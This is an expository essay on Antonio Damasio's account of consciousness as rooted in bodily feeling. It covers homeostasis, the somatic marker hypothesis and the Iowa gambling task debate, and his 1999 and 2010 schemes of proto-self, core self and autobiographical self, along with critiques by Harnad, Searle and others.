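# Antonio Damasio's account of consciousness as feeling, and the role of the self in it

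## The question and the words it needs

Antonio Damasio is a Portuguese neurologist who has worked for more than thirty years on how consciousness arises. He argues that it begins in the body, with feelings such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being, through which a living creature comes to know how its own life is going. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024), Antonio and Hanna Damasio call these feelings the "inaugural" events of consciousness. The Champalimaud Foundation's podcast episode with him, *The Humble Origins of Consciousness* (2026), summarises his view as people being conscious because they feel, rather than feeling because they are conscious.

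In a passage in Closer To Truth's *Damasio’s Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, Damasio describes a "cognitive path", which most researchers follow. It ties consciousness to perception (especially vision), memory and reasoning, and so treats it as a late and complex product of evolution. Damasio follows what he calls the "affect path", affect being the general word for feeling and mood, and dates consciousness much earlier. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he recalls that his close friend Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, used to argue with him about this. Crick thought that such a distinguished ability had to come from the most distinguished part of the brain, the cerebral cortex, while Damasio thought it came from the basic processes of staying alive.

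Damasio's account of consciousness is one of many. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted over 200 distinct approaches to explaining consciousness. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, contrast their view with three of the best known. Global workspace theory holds that a mental content becomes conscious when it is available to the whole brain at once. Integrated information theory explains consciousness by how far a system forms a unified whole. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it.

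### Damasio and his books

Damasio was born in Lisbon in 1944 and earned his medical degree there in 1969 and his doctorate in 1974. According to his university profile, USC Dornsife's *Antonio Damasio* (2026), he moved to the University of Iowa in 1975, headed its neurology department from 1986 to 2005, and then went to the University of Southern California, where he directs the Brain and Creativity Institute.

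Damasio came to his subject through patients. In an interview with the journalist Manuela Lenzen (Lenzen, in *Feeling Our Emotions*), he recalled wondering what was missing in a person who could do very well on an intelligence test but could not organise his own life. Such people could argue rationally but still took needless risks. Most of them had injuries to the forebrain, the large front part of the brain, and tests showed that they lacked normal emotional reactions. He and Hanna Damasio went on to build one of the world's largest databases of brain injuries, with hundreds of lesion studies and diagnostic images. Much of the evidence for his account of consciousness relies on the inference that if damage in one place regularly takes away an ability, that place probably contributes to it.

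He developed the account in six books before 2026 and restated it in a seventh:

- *Descartes' Error* (1994), on what emotion and the body contribute to reasoning. The error is that of the philosopher René Descartes, who took mind and body to be separate things.
- *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), on consciousness itself, with a scheme of three levels of self.
- *Looking for Spinoza* (2003), on joy and sorrow, and on the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who thought that the human mind is at bottom an idea of the body.
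- *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), on how the brain constructs a conscious mind.
- *The Strange Order of Things* (2018), on life, feeling and the making of cultures.
- *Feeling & Knowing* (2021), a short book on how minds become conscious.
- *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, which came out in the United States in September 2026, after the French, Portuguese and Spanish translations.

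### The vocabulary

Damasio gives several everyday words his own meanings, and much confusion about his views comes from reading those words in their ordinary sense.

*Homeostasis* is the regulation that keeps a living body within the range in which it can survive. When blood sugar falls, the stomach churns, saliva flows and the animal looks for food. These responses stop once it has eaten and its blood sugar has recovered. Biologists usually apply the term to quantities such as temperature, acidity and nutrients. According to proto.life's *the genius of our lizard brain* (2018), Damasio thinks this is too narrow and extends the term to conditions in which an organism can flourish as well as survive. He also objects to picturing homeostasis as a balance point. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he compared a living body to a juggler who must keep moving because once one ball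 drops the rest will follow. Some states compatible with life are better than others, and ordinary language has words for these grades: sickness, malaise, well-being and flourishing.

Damasio distinguishes *emotion* from *feeling*, which most speakers treat as near-synonyms. An emotion is a set of changes in body and behaviour that other people could in principle observe. In fear, the heart races, the mouth dries, the skin turns pale and the muscles contract, all automatically. The feeling of fear is the private experience of being in that state. English uses the same word for both, so "she was afraid" can describe either. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) adds a further term, *drive*, for the inborn programmes that serve basic needs, such as hunger and thirst. Drives mostly start with a need inside the body, whereas emotions mostly start with something a person perceives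 or remembers, such as a bear or bad news. Both can lead to feelings. Damasio calls the feelings that reflect the state of life in the body *homeostatic feelings*. They include hunger, thirst, pain, malaise and well-being, and his later work relies mostly on these.

*Interoception* is the nervous system's sensing of the inside of the body: a full stomach, a pounding heart, a shortage of air. *Exteroception* is sensing the outside world by sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. A separate sense, proprioception, registers the position and movement of muscles and joints. Damasio ties feeling closely to interoception. In *I Feel, Therefore I Am* (Nautilus, 2022), an extract from *Feeling & Knowing*, he writes that people perceive the landscape and the furniture but do not, strictly speaking, feel them. These perceptions may stir an emotion, he writes, and what people then feel is the condition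 of their own organism.

In *The Feeling of What Happens*, as quoted on Yanase's blog (2012), Damasio defines an *image* as "a mental pattern in any of the sensory modalities". A remembered tune is an image, and so are the scratch of wool on the neck and a general sense of being well. Each image is based on a *map*, a pattern of activity in nerve cells that corresponds to features of the thing it represents, as activity in the visual system corresponds to the shapes and positions of objects in view. According to the glossary *Damasios Terms* (2013), an image may be conscious or non-conscious, so a large part of Damasio's problem is to explain what makes an image conscious.

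*Valence* is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a feeling. The smell of coffee may be neutral to one person and pleasant to another, but nausea is unpleasant in itself. Damasio explains valence by homeostasis. Any state of the body is either good or bad for survival, and the feeling of that state is pleasant or unpleasant accordingly.

The remaining terms come from philosophy. *Phenomenal consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be in a given state. The wording goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Lewis (2026) quotes him in *The View From Inside* and gives the tang of a lemon on the tongue as one example. Many bodily processes lack this quality, such as the narrowing of the pupils in bright light.

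*Self-consciousness* is awareness of oneself as oneself, as when someone recognises her face in a mirror, blushes at a blunder or worries about her old age. A person can seemingly taste a lemon without being aware of herself in this way, so many philosophers distinguish consciousness from self-consciousness. Damasio is less sure that the first can occur without the second. He wrote in *The Feeling of What Happens* that if "self-consciousness" means only consciousness with some sense of self, then all human consciousness is self-consciousness.

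The *hard problem*, as the philosopher David Chalmers named it, is the question of why physical processes are accompanied by any experience at all. A physiologist could fully explain how a lemon's acid acts on the tongue, how the signal travels to the brain and how the face puckers, and we could still ask why the lemon tastes of anything. Damasio accepts that there is a problem but objects to the usual wording, which asks how processes "in the brain" give rise to experience. He thinks the rest of the body has to be part of the answer.

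### The parts of the brain

Signals from inside the body reach the brain mainly by two routes. One is the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with the heart, lungs and gut. According to Singer and Damasio, about 80 per cent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain. The other route runs through the spinal cord and carries signals about pain and temperature, among other things.

Both routes lead to the *brain stem*, the old part of the brain between the spinal cord and the forebrain, which regulates breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness. It contains many nuclei, which are compact clusters of nerve cells. The nucleus tractus solitarius receives the signals of the vagus nerve. Two others that matter to Damasio are the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey. Damasio and Carvalho place the first integrated maps of the whole body's interior in the brain stem.

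The *thalamus*, a pair of egg-shaped structures above the brain stem, passes most sensory signals to the cortex. The *hypothalamus*, a much smaller region just below it, controls hunger, thirst, body temperature and the release of many hormones. The *cerebral cortex* is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It has regions for sight, hearing and touch, and much of memory, language and reasoning depends on it. One part of it, the *insula*, lies in a deep fold at the side of the brain. The insula receives signals from inside the body and maps the body's interior in detail. The brain stem also maps the interior, so the brain has at least two maps of it.

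### A thirsty walker

Suppose that a woman has been walking in the hills since morning. It is hot, and her bottle is empty.

She has sweated out more water than salt, so her blood has become more concentrated (its osmolarity has risen). A small structure in her brain, the subfornical organ, detects the change and signals to the hypothalamus, and her kidneys begin to hold back water. Her mouth dries, and she grows tired and irritable. This bodily change is what Damasio and Carvalho call a drive. A doctor could detect much of it from a blood sample, and some of it can happen without her noticing.

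Then she is thirsty. The thirst is a feeling, an experience of her body's condition. Its unpleasant valence pushes her to look for water. A companion can see her lick her lips, but only she feels the thirst.

Round the next bend she hears running water and then sees a stream. The sound and the sight are exteroceptive images, and in Damasio's strict usage she perceives the stream but does not feel it. But the sight may well set off an emotion. Her face relaxes, her pace quickens, and she feels the change in herself as relief.

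She also notices sheep on the slope above. She remembers being ill after drinking from a stream like this one, wonders how far it is to the village, and tells herself she had better wait. This is thought, which works on images from perception and memory and can put them into words. Singer and Damasio divide the conscious mind similarly, into homeostatic feelings, perceptions, reflections, and the translation of any of these into language. They call the homeostatic feelings the "feeling mind" and the rest the "modern mind", because they think the rest evolved later.

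Damasio looks for the walker's consciousness in her thirst, whereas a theorist on the cognitive path would look for it in her seeing the stream or thinking about it. Three questions run through everything he has written on the subject. The first is whether a feeling is a picture of the body in the brain or something that the body and nervous system produce together. The second is whether feeling arises in the brain stem, in the insula, or only through the interaction between the brain and the rest of the body. The third is whether experience requires a self that exists before the thirst, or whether being thirsty is enough to make the walker a self.

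## 1994 to 1999: feeling as perception of the body, and three levels of self

Damasio built his account of feeling on a proposal made in 1884 by the American philosopher and psychologist William James, that a person's feeling of fear is her perception of changes in her own body. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio altered the idea and used it to explain how people make decisions. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he turned it into a theory of consciousness in which the self became central.

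### James and Cannon

James argued in *What is an Emotion?* that the bodily reaction comes before the emotion. Seeing a bear directly causes changes in the body, and our feeling of those changes as they happen is the emotion, so we are "afraid because we tremble". On the ordinary view, the fear comes first and makes us run. James limited his claim to emotions with an obvious bodily expression, such as fear, anger and grief, and set aside quieter pleasures such as solving a problem.

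James's main argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine being terrified, then take away the racing heart, the shallow breath, the trembling lips, the weak legs and the gooseflesh. He thought that only a cool judgement that the situation was dangerous would remain. Similarly, he thought that rage without the flushed face and clenched teeth would be only an opinion that somebody deserved punishment. He admitted that some people tried this and disagreed, which is a problem for an argument that rests on introspection.

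James's theory also required the body to react before the emotion begins. When a dark shape moves in the woods, he wrote, the heart stops before we think of danger. As a boy of seven or eight, he watched a horse being bled, stirred the bucket of blood with a stick out of curiosity, and fainted, although he had never heard that the sight of blood could make people faint. He also held that each emotion involves so many organs that every shade of feeling could have its own bodily pattern.

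In *The James-Lange theory of emotions*, the physiologist Walter Cannon (1927) criticised James's theory and the similar one Carl Lange had published in 1885. He denied that the internal organs and the muscles give an emotion its quality. The textbook chapter *Classical Theories of Emotion* gives two of his reasons. Cats and other animals still showed emotional responses when their brains could no longer communicate with their bodies. Several different emotions also come with the same bodily changes. If the heart races in both fear and anger, a racing heart cannot be what makes fear feel different from anger.

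In Damasio's terms, the animal experiments concern emotion, not feeling, and don't show whether a hissing cat feels anything. Cannon's point that different emotions share bodily changes is harder to answer, because James's theory requires each emotion to have its own pattern in the body. Whether each emotion does depends on how much of the body one counts. Damasio counts all of it, including the muscles and skeleton, the internal organs and the chemistry of the fluids that surround the cells.

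### The body loop and the "as-if" loop

Damasio acknowledges his debt to James but, according to Vršič (2023), in *Body in Mind*, thinks James gave too little weight to the evaluation that precedes the bodily reaction and to the changes in thinking that go with it. A letter from the tax office, for example, frightens an adult only because of what she has learned, whereas a bear may frighten us without any preparation. James had seen this difficulty and replied that a bodily reaction which evolved for one purpose can acquire new triggers. Much of Damasio's work in the 1990s concerns how the brain links new triggers to these reactions.

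In his version, the brain first forms an image of the letter in its sensory regions. The image activates regions that trigger emotions, mainly the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in the side of the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. These regions signal to the hypothalamus and the brain stem, which change the woman's heartbeat, hormones, posture and face. Signals about these changes then return to the brain, and the regions that map the body (the somatosensory cortices, in which Damasio includes the insula) change their pattern of activity. This is the *body loop*. If she becomes conscious of the new pattern, she has a feeling.

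The larger departure from James is the *"as-if" body loop*, in which the brain bypasses the body. The triggering regions signal directly to the somatosensory cortices, which adopt the pattern they would have had if the heart had raced and the stomach tightened. Someone who imagines an embarrassing scene may feel some of the embarrassment this way without blushing. This is faster than a real bodily change and uses less energy. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, suggested that the body loop came first, in evolution and in each person's development, and that we may now use the "as-if" loop more often.

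The "as-if" loop gives Damasio an answer to Cannon. If an animal or a patient loses the signals from the body and still has feelings, the brain may be simulating the body. But this makes the theory harder to test, because a feeling without any bodily change no longer counts against it. We can still test whether the somatosensory regions are active during feelings both with and without bodily change.

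Vršič describes how Damasio and his colleagues looked for this activity. They asked people to recall a strong emotional episode from their lives and scanned their brains with positron emission tomography, which can track changes in blood flow. They found changes in the insula and a second somatosensory region, in the cingulate cortex (a strip on the inner face of each half of the brain), and in the hypothalamus and parts of the brain stem. These results fit the theory, but a scan cannot show whether the activity makes up the feeling or only accompanies it.

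### Somatic markers

The two loops were meant to explain what had gone wrong in Damasio's patients. One patient, known as E.V.R., had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes how he repeatedly decided against his own interest and failed to learn from the results. Yet his memory was sound, he made perfect scores on a standard card-sorting test of flexible thinking, and he did as well as healthy people when researchers put social problems and moral dilemmas to him in words.

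Phineas Gage, a railway worker in Vermont, was a famous earlier case. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through his head. He survived, but people who knew him reported that his character had changed. Suárez-Ruíz, Luisi and Manzini (2025) note in *‘Marcador somático’ en clave evolutiva* that the case partly inspired Damasio's hypothesis. It is weak evidence, because researchers have had to reconstruct the injury from the skull and the story of Gage's later life is partly anecdote.

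Damasio found a better clue in his modern patients' weak emotional reactions. He could find no fault in their knowledge, language, attention or working memory that would explain their poor choices, so he inferred that weakened emotion was part of the cause.

Suppose a man has twice lent money to a charming friend and lost it both times. According to the *somatic marker hypothesis* (*soma* is Greek for body), his ventromedial prefrontal cortex has stored a link between this kind of situation and the unpleasant bodily state that went with it. It does not need to store the state, since the brain can re-create it when needed. When the friend asks for a third loan, the man recalls the facts as images. At nearly the same time, the stored link brings back the unpleasant state through the body loop or the "as-if" loop. The state occurs alongside his image of lending the money again and marks that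 option as bad.

The marker works as an alarm if he notices it. Damasio thinks it can bias his choice even if he doesn't, for instance by altering the release of the chemical messenger dopamine. Either way, it removes some options early, and the man can apply logic to the few that remain. A patient with ventromedial damage remembers the two lost loans perfectly well, but no bodily state comes with the memory, so all the options look about equally good. He must either reason through every one, which is slow and unreliable, or choose on impulse.

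Damasio's group first tested this with pictures. They used the skin conductance response, a small change in the skin's electrical conductivity caused by sweating, as a sign that the body was reacting. Healthy people, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and patients with ventromedial damage all responded normally to a loud noise. All three groups then looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones of mutilation or social catastrophe. The first two groups reacted to the disturbing pictures, but the ventromedial patients did not.

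### The card game

To imitate real-life decisions, the group then designed a task that psychologists now call the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and tries to end up with as much as possible. She turns over one card at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty. She doesn't know the schedule of penalties or that the game will end after 100 cards.

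| Deck | Win per card | Penalties | Total penalty in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | frequent, smaller | $1,250 | lose $250 |
| B | $100 | rare, larger | $1,250 | lose $250 |
| C | $50 | frequent, smaller | $250 | gain $250 |
| D | $50 | rare, larger | $250 | gain $250 |

Bechara and colleagues tested 44 healthy people, E.V.R., six patients whose brain damage and decision-making resembled his, and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while because they gave larger rewards, and then moved towards C and D. The nine patients with other injuries did the same. E.V.R. and the six patients like him kept going back to A and B. Healthy players improved with repetition, but E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month later, a day after that, and six months later.

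The patients did respond to losses. After a heavy penalty they avoided the deck for a few turns, as everyone did, but then returned to it. In another version, the penalties came first and the rewards later, and the patients again followed the immediate result. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future in general, rather than especially drawn to rewards or insensitive to punishment.

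A later experiment also measured how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat slightly in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on. The ventromedial patients sweated normally after a loss but never in anticipation of one.

In their next experiment, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew about what was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. Before the hunch, they were already sweating when about to draw from the bad decks and starting to prefer the good ones. Several of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The researchers took this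 to mean that bodily signals had been guiding the healthy players' choices before the players consciously knew why.

### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the questions had been too vague, since people often keep a tentative idea to themselves when asked an open question. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, said how much they expected it to yield, estimated its usual win, the chance of a loss and the average size of a loss, and named the deck they would choose if they could keep only one. Maia and McClelland used the estimates to calculate what a player should expect from each deck, subtracting the average loss, multiplied by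 its probability, from the usual win.

Maia and McClelland also judged good play differently, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had so far done best for that player. They did this because the order of the cards is fixed, and the $100 decks are ahead early in the game. One of them pays out nine times before its first loss of $1,250.

The original questions produced the original results. With the questionnaire, most players could already name one of the best decks at the first check, after 20 cards. Nearly every player who chose well on a given card could give figures that justified the choice. The players knew the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. If they knew that much, they may have sweated before a bad deck because they consciously expected to lose.

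The rest of the evidence also had problems. Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the widest swings between wins and losses. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, which suggests that sweating reflects risk rather than whether a deck is bad. Fellows and Farah reshuffled the cards so that the $100 decks no longer had their early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland therefore suggested that the patients have trouble giving up a habit after it stops paying, a deficit in reversal learning. They also pointed out that each card's wins and losses come immediately, so even a person who cared only about the next card could learn to play well.

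Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the critics had disputed a claim the hypothesis does not make. Their hypothesis is that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not those signals are conscious, and however much people know about the decks. Some of their patients understood the game and still lost, as one would expect if knowledge without emotion cannot guide action. If sweating simply follows from knowing that a deck is bad, these patients should have sweated too. On reversal learning, they argued that a person needs a "stop" signal to abandon a habit, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker.

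Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that by card 50 at least 80 per cent of their players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones, and that the 1997 study had found no statistically significant difference in sweating before that point. They also offered a different explanation for the patients' bad choices. The ventromedial cortex has one set of connections that produces bodily reactions and another, to a deeper region called the striatum, that can guide action directly. An injury could easily cut both, and then the lack of sweating would accompany the bad choices without causing them.

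Damasio's best evidence here is the patients who know which choices are bad and still make them, but a break anywhere between knowledge and action would cause the same behavior. Maia and McClelland claimed only that nothing observed so far requires his hypothesis, and I see no result in the exchange that does.

Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence reviewed the hypothesis and observed that the case for it rests largely on this one game. Philosophers remain interested in it, and Suárez-Ruíz and colleagues count the somatic marker among the concepts of Damasio's that have most attracted philosophers. The hypothesis is still a reasonable conjecture about decisions, but the support for it is weaker than it seemed in 1997.

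The somatic marker hypothesis would not explain consciousness even if it were fully established. Damasio wrote in 1996 that it presupposes "an operative self and consciousness" and that he would not discuss the basis of either. In his account, a marker can influence a decision without the person feeling it, and the same bodily pattern becomes a feeling only when the person attends to it. He therefore still had to explain how a body map that a person experiences differs from one that guides her without her awareness.

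### The three levels of self

*The Feeling of What Happens* is his first attempt to do so. He divided the problem into two parts. The first is how the brain makes the "movie-in-the-brain", the stream of images of sights, sounds and so on. The second is how it produces the sense that the movie has an owner who is watching it. Damasio put most of his effort into the second part, which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, reviewing the book for Scientific American (1999), thought researchers had widely neglected.

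Suppose that the thirsty walker has reached her stream and that an adder is lying on a stone beside it.

Before the walker sees the snake, her brain is tracking her body. Nuclei in the brain stem and hypothalamus, along with other regions, register the concentration of her blood, her temperature, her heartbeat and the position of her limbs. Damasio calls this collection of maps the *proto-self*. It is not conscious and holds no knowledge. It matters to his theory because it is comparatively stable. What the walker sees keeps changing, but she has the same body throughout, and homeostasis keeps its inner state fairly steady.

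Then light from the adder reaches her eyes, and her visual cortex forms an image of the snake. In response, her eyes fix on the snake and focus, her neck and back stiffen, her heart speeds up and she holds her breath. Some of these changes are needed to look at any object, and others are part of the emotion of fear. All of them alter the proto-self. Her brain now contains a map of the snake and a map of her body as it has changed in response to the snake.

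Damasio calls these first-order maps, because each represents a thing. His central proposal is that the brain then makes a *second-order* map, which represents the relation between them. It covers the body before the snake arrived, the snake's arrival, and the body afterwards. Damasio describes this as a story without words, in which something happens to the organism. He holds that the story is itself an image, of the kind that makes up a feeling. It gives the walker a sense of being the one who sees the snake, and makes the image of the snake more vivid.

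That momentary sense is the *core self*, and the state she is in is *core consciousness*. Core consciousness covers one moment and one place. It does not depend on language, reasoning or memory in the ordinary sense, and Damasio thinks some other animals have it. When the walker looks from the snake to the path behind her, the path changes her body in turn and her brain makes a new account. The core self seems continuous to her because there is always some object, even if it is only a thought or an ache. Damasio calls the self an answer to a question that nobody asked, a phrase that Metzinger particularly liked.

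The last step needs memory. The walker remembers her own name, that an adder bit her brother when they were children, that she is nervous of snakes, and that she has promised to be home by six. Damasio treats each memory as another object, which the brain relates to the body just as it did with the snake. Together they give her an *autobiographical self*, the sense of being one person with a past and an expected future. The wider awareness that comes with it is *extended consciousness*. According to Metzinger's review in Scientific American, Damasio thought far fewer species have extended consciousness than have core consciousness.

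For James, the feeling of fear was the perception of the body's reaction. In Damasio's 1999 account, a walker who meets a snake consciously feels her fear only when her brain also represents how the snake caused that reaction.

### Seizures, mutism and amnesia

Damasio's evidence that core consciousness, extended consciousness and wakefulness are distinct came from patients who lose one of them and keep another.

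In an absence seizure, a form of epilepsy, a person stops mid-sentence, stares for several seconds and then carries on without knowing that anything has happened. Sometimes the seizure is followed by an automatism, in which the person moves about and does fairly complicated things. Damasio describes a man who froze while the two of them were talking, then drank from his coffee cup, fumbled with a flower vase and walked out into the corridor without answering questions. Afterwards he remembered none of it. Because the man was awake and could see well enough to find the cup, Damasio concluded that wakefulness, simple attention and the forming of images had continued without core consciousness. The man's face also showed no emotion, which fits Damasio's claim that consciousness and emotion fail together.

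Patients with akinetic mutism lie awake with their eyes open but hardly speak or do anything on purpose. Damage to the front of the cingulate cortex on both sides of the brain often causes the condition. Damasio knew a woman who recovered after months of this, and she could recall no particular experience from that time, nor any distress at being unable to talk. He believed she had lost both core and extended consciousness while remaining awake. This is one reason he proposed the cingulate cortex as a main site for the second-order map. He expected damage to the upper brain stem, where he located much of the proto-self, to cause even deeper losses.

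Damasio's patient David had lost most of both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, to an infection. He could learn no new facts, remembered events for less than a minute, and could recall little more than generalities about his own life. But he was awake and attentive, showed emotions, had preferences, and talked sensibly about what was in front of him. Damasio thought David's core consciousness was intact, but that the damage to his memory had removed most of his autobiographical self and with it his extended consciousness.

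David's case is the easiest to interpret, because he could answer questions while he was in the state that interested Damasio. It is good evidence that a person can be conscious without much of a remembered past. The seizures are harder to interpret, because a person in an automatism cannot speak during it or remember it afterwards, so no neurologist can be sure that he felt nothing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem in *Explaining the Mind* (Harnad 2001), his review of the book. The woman with akinetic mutism also had to report from memory, and her silence might have come more from losing the will to act than from losing experience.

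The cases also support the lower levels of the scheme less firmly than the upper one. Damasio found patients with core consciousness and hardly any extended consciousness, and none with the reverse, as we would expect if the autobiographical self depends on the core self. But when core consciousness fails, the patient seems to lose the world and the sense of self at the same moment. This is equally compatible with Damasio's claim that the sense of self makes images conscious and with the simpler claim that consciousness as a whole has failed, including the sense of self as one of its contents. To tell these apart we would need a patient who had experiences without any sense that they were hers, and none of the three conditions provides one.

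### Why any of it should be felt

Philosophers soon reviewed the book. A. C. Grayling's review appeared in the Literary Review in February 2000, a few months after Metzinger's. Metzinger mostly praised the book, and he admitted that he might be blind to its faults because its theory was so close to his own. He too thought that the content of consciousness is a relation between a perceiving self and an object, but he added that the organism must be unable to recognise that its picture of this relation is only a model. If it cannot recognise this, he argued, it will take itself to be present in a world, and a simple first-person perspective must arise.

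Harnad granted that readers could learn much from Damasio's book about which parts of the brain are active when people feel things, and about how consciousness breaks down. But he thought Damasio explained only how one feeling state differs from another, from the simplest to that of a philosopher reflecting on his own mind, and skipped the step from not feeling to feeling, which is the hard problem. He gave the example of pain, arguing that a full account of what an injury signal does for an animal would not explain why the signal hurts.

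Harnad also accused Damasio of using the word "emotion" to hide the gap. If emotions are movements and bodily changes, he said, they are not yet feelings, and if they are feelings that nobody feels, the idea contradicts itself. The first objection is unfair, because Damasio explicitly defines emotion as the observable changes. The second is more damaging. In *The Feeling of What Happens*, Damasio distinguishes an emotion, a feeling that the brain may represent without consciousness, and a feeling that the person knows she has. The middle stage does look like an unfelt feeling. Damasio could answer that he means only a map of the body that could become a feeling, but then his explanation of why anything is felt would rest entirely on the second-order map.

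It is not clear that the second-order map can explain feeling. An insulin pump with a glucose sensor measures the state of a living body, and a slightly more advanced one could record that the wearer ate at noon and that her blood sugar rose because of it. The pump would then represent a body, something that affected the body, and the relation between the two. Few people would conclude that it feels anything. Damasio can reply that the brain's maps are far richer, that they never stop, and that they belong to the organism whose life is at stake. These differences are real, but the explanation would then depend on them, and representing a relation would be only one part of it.

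Harnad's objection would apply to any theory of this type, because he believes that no account of what feelings do could explain why they exist. Someone who does not share that view can still learn a good deal from the 1999 scheme, which offers an explanation of why experience seems to belong to somebody and why that somebody is so closely tied to a body. But the scheme doesn't provide an independent account of feeling, since the core self is supposed to make images conscious, and Damasio describes the core self as a kind of feeling.

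The walker's thirst illustrates the difficulty. In the 1999 scheme, her brain can map the dryness of her body for an hour, but she doesn't feel thirsty until a core self arises to experience the thirst. In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), Damasio put feelings of this kind, which he now called primordial feelings, at the bottom of the structure.

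## 2010: "Self Comes to Mind" and whether experience needs a self

By 2010 Damasio had grown dissatisfied with his account of consciousness, and he wrote *Self Comes to Mind* to start over. According to USC Dornsife's *Who We Are*, he asked how the brain constructs a mind and how it makes that mind conscious. In his new account, a brain can make a mind that is not yet conscious, and the mind becomes conscious when the brain adds a self. This differs from ordinary speech, in which having a mind and being conscious are much the same thing.

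### A mind without an owner

In extracts from the book printed in Weintraub's *Art & Science Peer Into the Mind* (2011), Damasio asks the reader to imagine putting a thin slice of the cerebral cortex under a microscope. The nerve cells form a grid, which he compares to the street plan of Manhattan. At any moment some cells are active and others are not, and together they make a changing pattern on the grid. When small circuits work together across large networks to form such patterns, the brain has a mind, and the patterns are the mind's images.

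While the thirsty walker looks for the path, her brain may also be mapping the strap on her shoulder and the bleating of the sheep. She notices neither, but both maps are part of her mind as Damasio uses the word.

Damasio believes that "conscious minds arise when a self process is added onto a basic mind process", a sentence that a reader quotes on the blog Inventing the Self. In his view, the self is a process that runs whenever we are conscious. He compares it to the conductor of an orchestra that starts playing without one. The playing brings the conductor into being, and the conductor then leads the orchestra. So Damasio does not think of the self as a small spectator that was in the brain from the start.

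On Damasio's account, a fully conscious person is awake, has a working mind, and has a sense of being the protagonist of what goes on in it. He opens the book by describing how he woke on a plane about to land in Los Angeles and knew almost at once that the man in the seat was him. It seemed instant, but he thinks the process takes several hundred milliseconds, and travellers who wake several time zones from home sometimes notice the delay.

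The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, suggested that an intuition Damasio never states explains why a self matters to consciousness in his theory. The intuition is that whenever I have an experience, I have it as mine, not as something that could belong to anybody. If consciousness always involves a self in this way, then studying how the brain makes a self looks like a good way to study consciousness. Damasio himself wrote that "the decisive step is making the images ours".

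### Feeling moves to the bottom

*Self Comes to Mind* keeps the 1999 names for the levels of self and the idea that a core self arises when an object changes the state of the body. It changes the lowest level, the proto-self, which in 1999 was a set of maps that nobody felt. The proto-self still consists of maps of the most stable aspects of the body, but its first products are now what Damasio calls *primordial feelings*. These give a creature a plain, wordless sense of having a living body, somewhere on a scale from pleasant to painful, and some such feeling is present whenever it is awake.

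He locates their origin in the upper brain stem and explains them by its connections to the body. Mapping a mountain does not change the mountain, but a brain that maps its own body also changes it, because the regions that receive the body's signals also send out commands. As the walker's blood becomes more concentrated, her brain stem and hypothalamus register the change and adjust her blood vessels, heartbeat and kidneys. These adjustments alter the next signals to arrive, and the cycle continues without a break. Body and brain are, in the book's words as quoted by Weintraub, "hitched to each other from birth to death". Damasio thinks this loop is why we feel the state of the body but only see the mountain.

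Searle thought the book made a new start in two ways, by paying attention to the brain stem and by giving the self a central place. He wrote that most people looking for the basis of consciousness had concentrated on the thalamus and cortex, presumably because the brain stem is so primitive, and he found their progress depressingly slow.

Damasio's account of the core self changes as a result. The walker's thirst no longer depends on the core self, because the discomfort comes before it. When she sees the stream, the sight modifies her proto-self, including its primordial feelings, and the core self is the sequence of images that describes this change. The images of the stream are then conscious and belong to her.

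The autobiographical self still depends on memory, and Damasio now had more to say about how the brain assembles it. He thought the brain needs to keep only a record of which things occurred together, not a recording of the event. In the conversation that Weintraub published, he explained this to the novelist Siri Hustvedt using their meeting as an example. Her pearls, her pink sweater, her voice and the ideas they were discussing engaged different regions of his brain. To remember the meeting, his brain would send signals from the record back to those regions, which would rebuild a paler and less reliable version, so he might one day swear the sweater was blue.

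Damasio proposed that the posteromedial cortex coordinates this rebuilding when a person thinks of her own life. This area lies on the inner faces of the two halves of the brain, towards the back, and includes the rear part of the cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus. In 1999 he had suggested the cingulate cortex as a main site for the second-order map on which core consciousness depended, so in the 2010 account part of the same region has a different task, one level up. His evidence included studies in which activity in the posteromedial cortex falls during deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

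Brain scans also show activity there when people judge their own personality or recognise their own face. But Christoff, Cosmelli and colleagues (2012) point out in *Specifying the self for cognitive neuroscience* that the same region is active when people recall facts, draw inferences or think about what somebody else believes, so it cannot be dedicated to the self alone. Damasio's account does not require it to be, because a region that coordinates memories would be active in most of those tasks.

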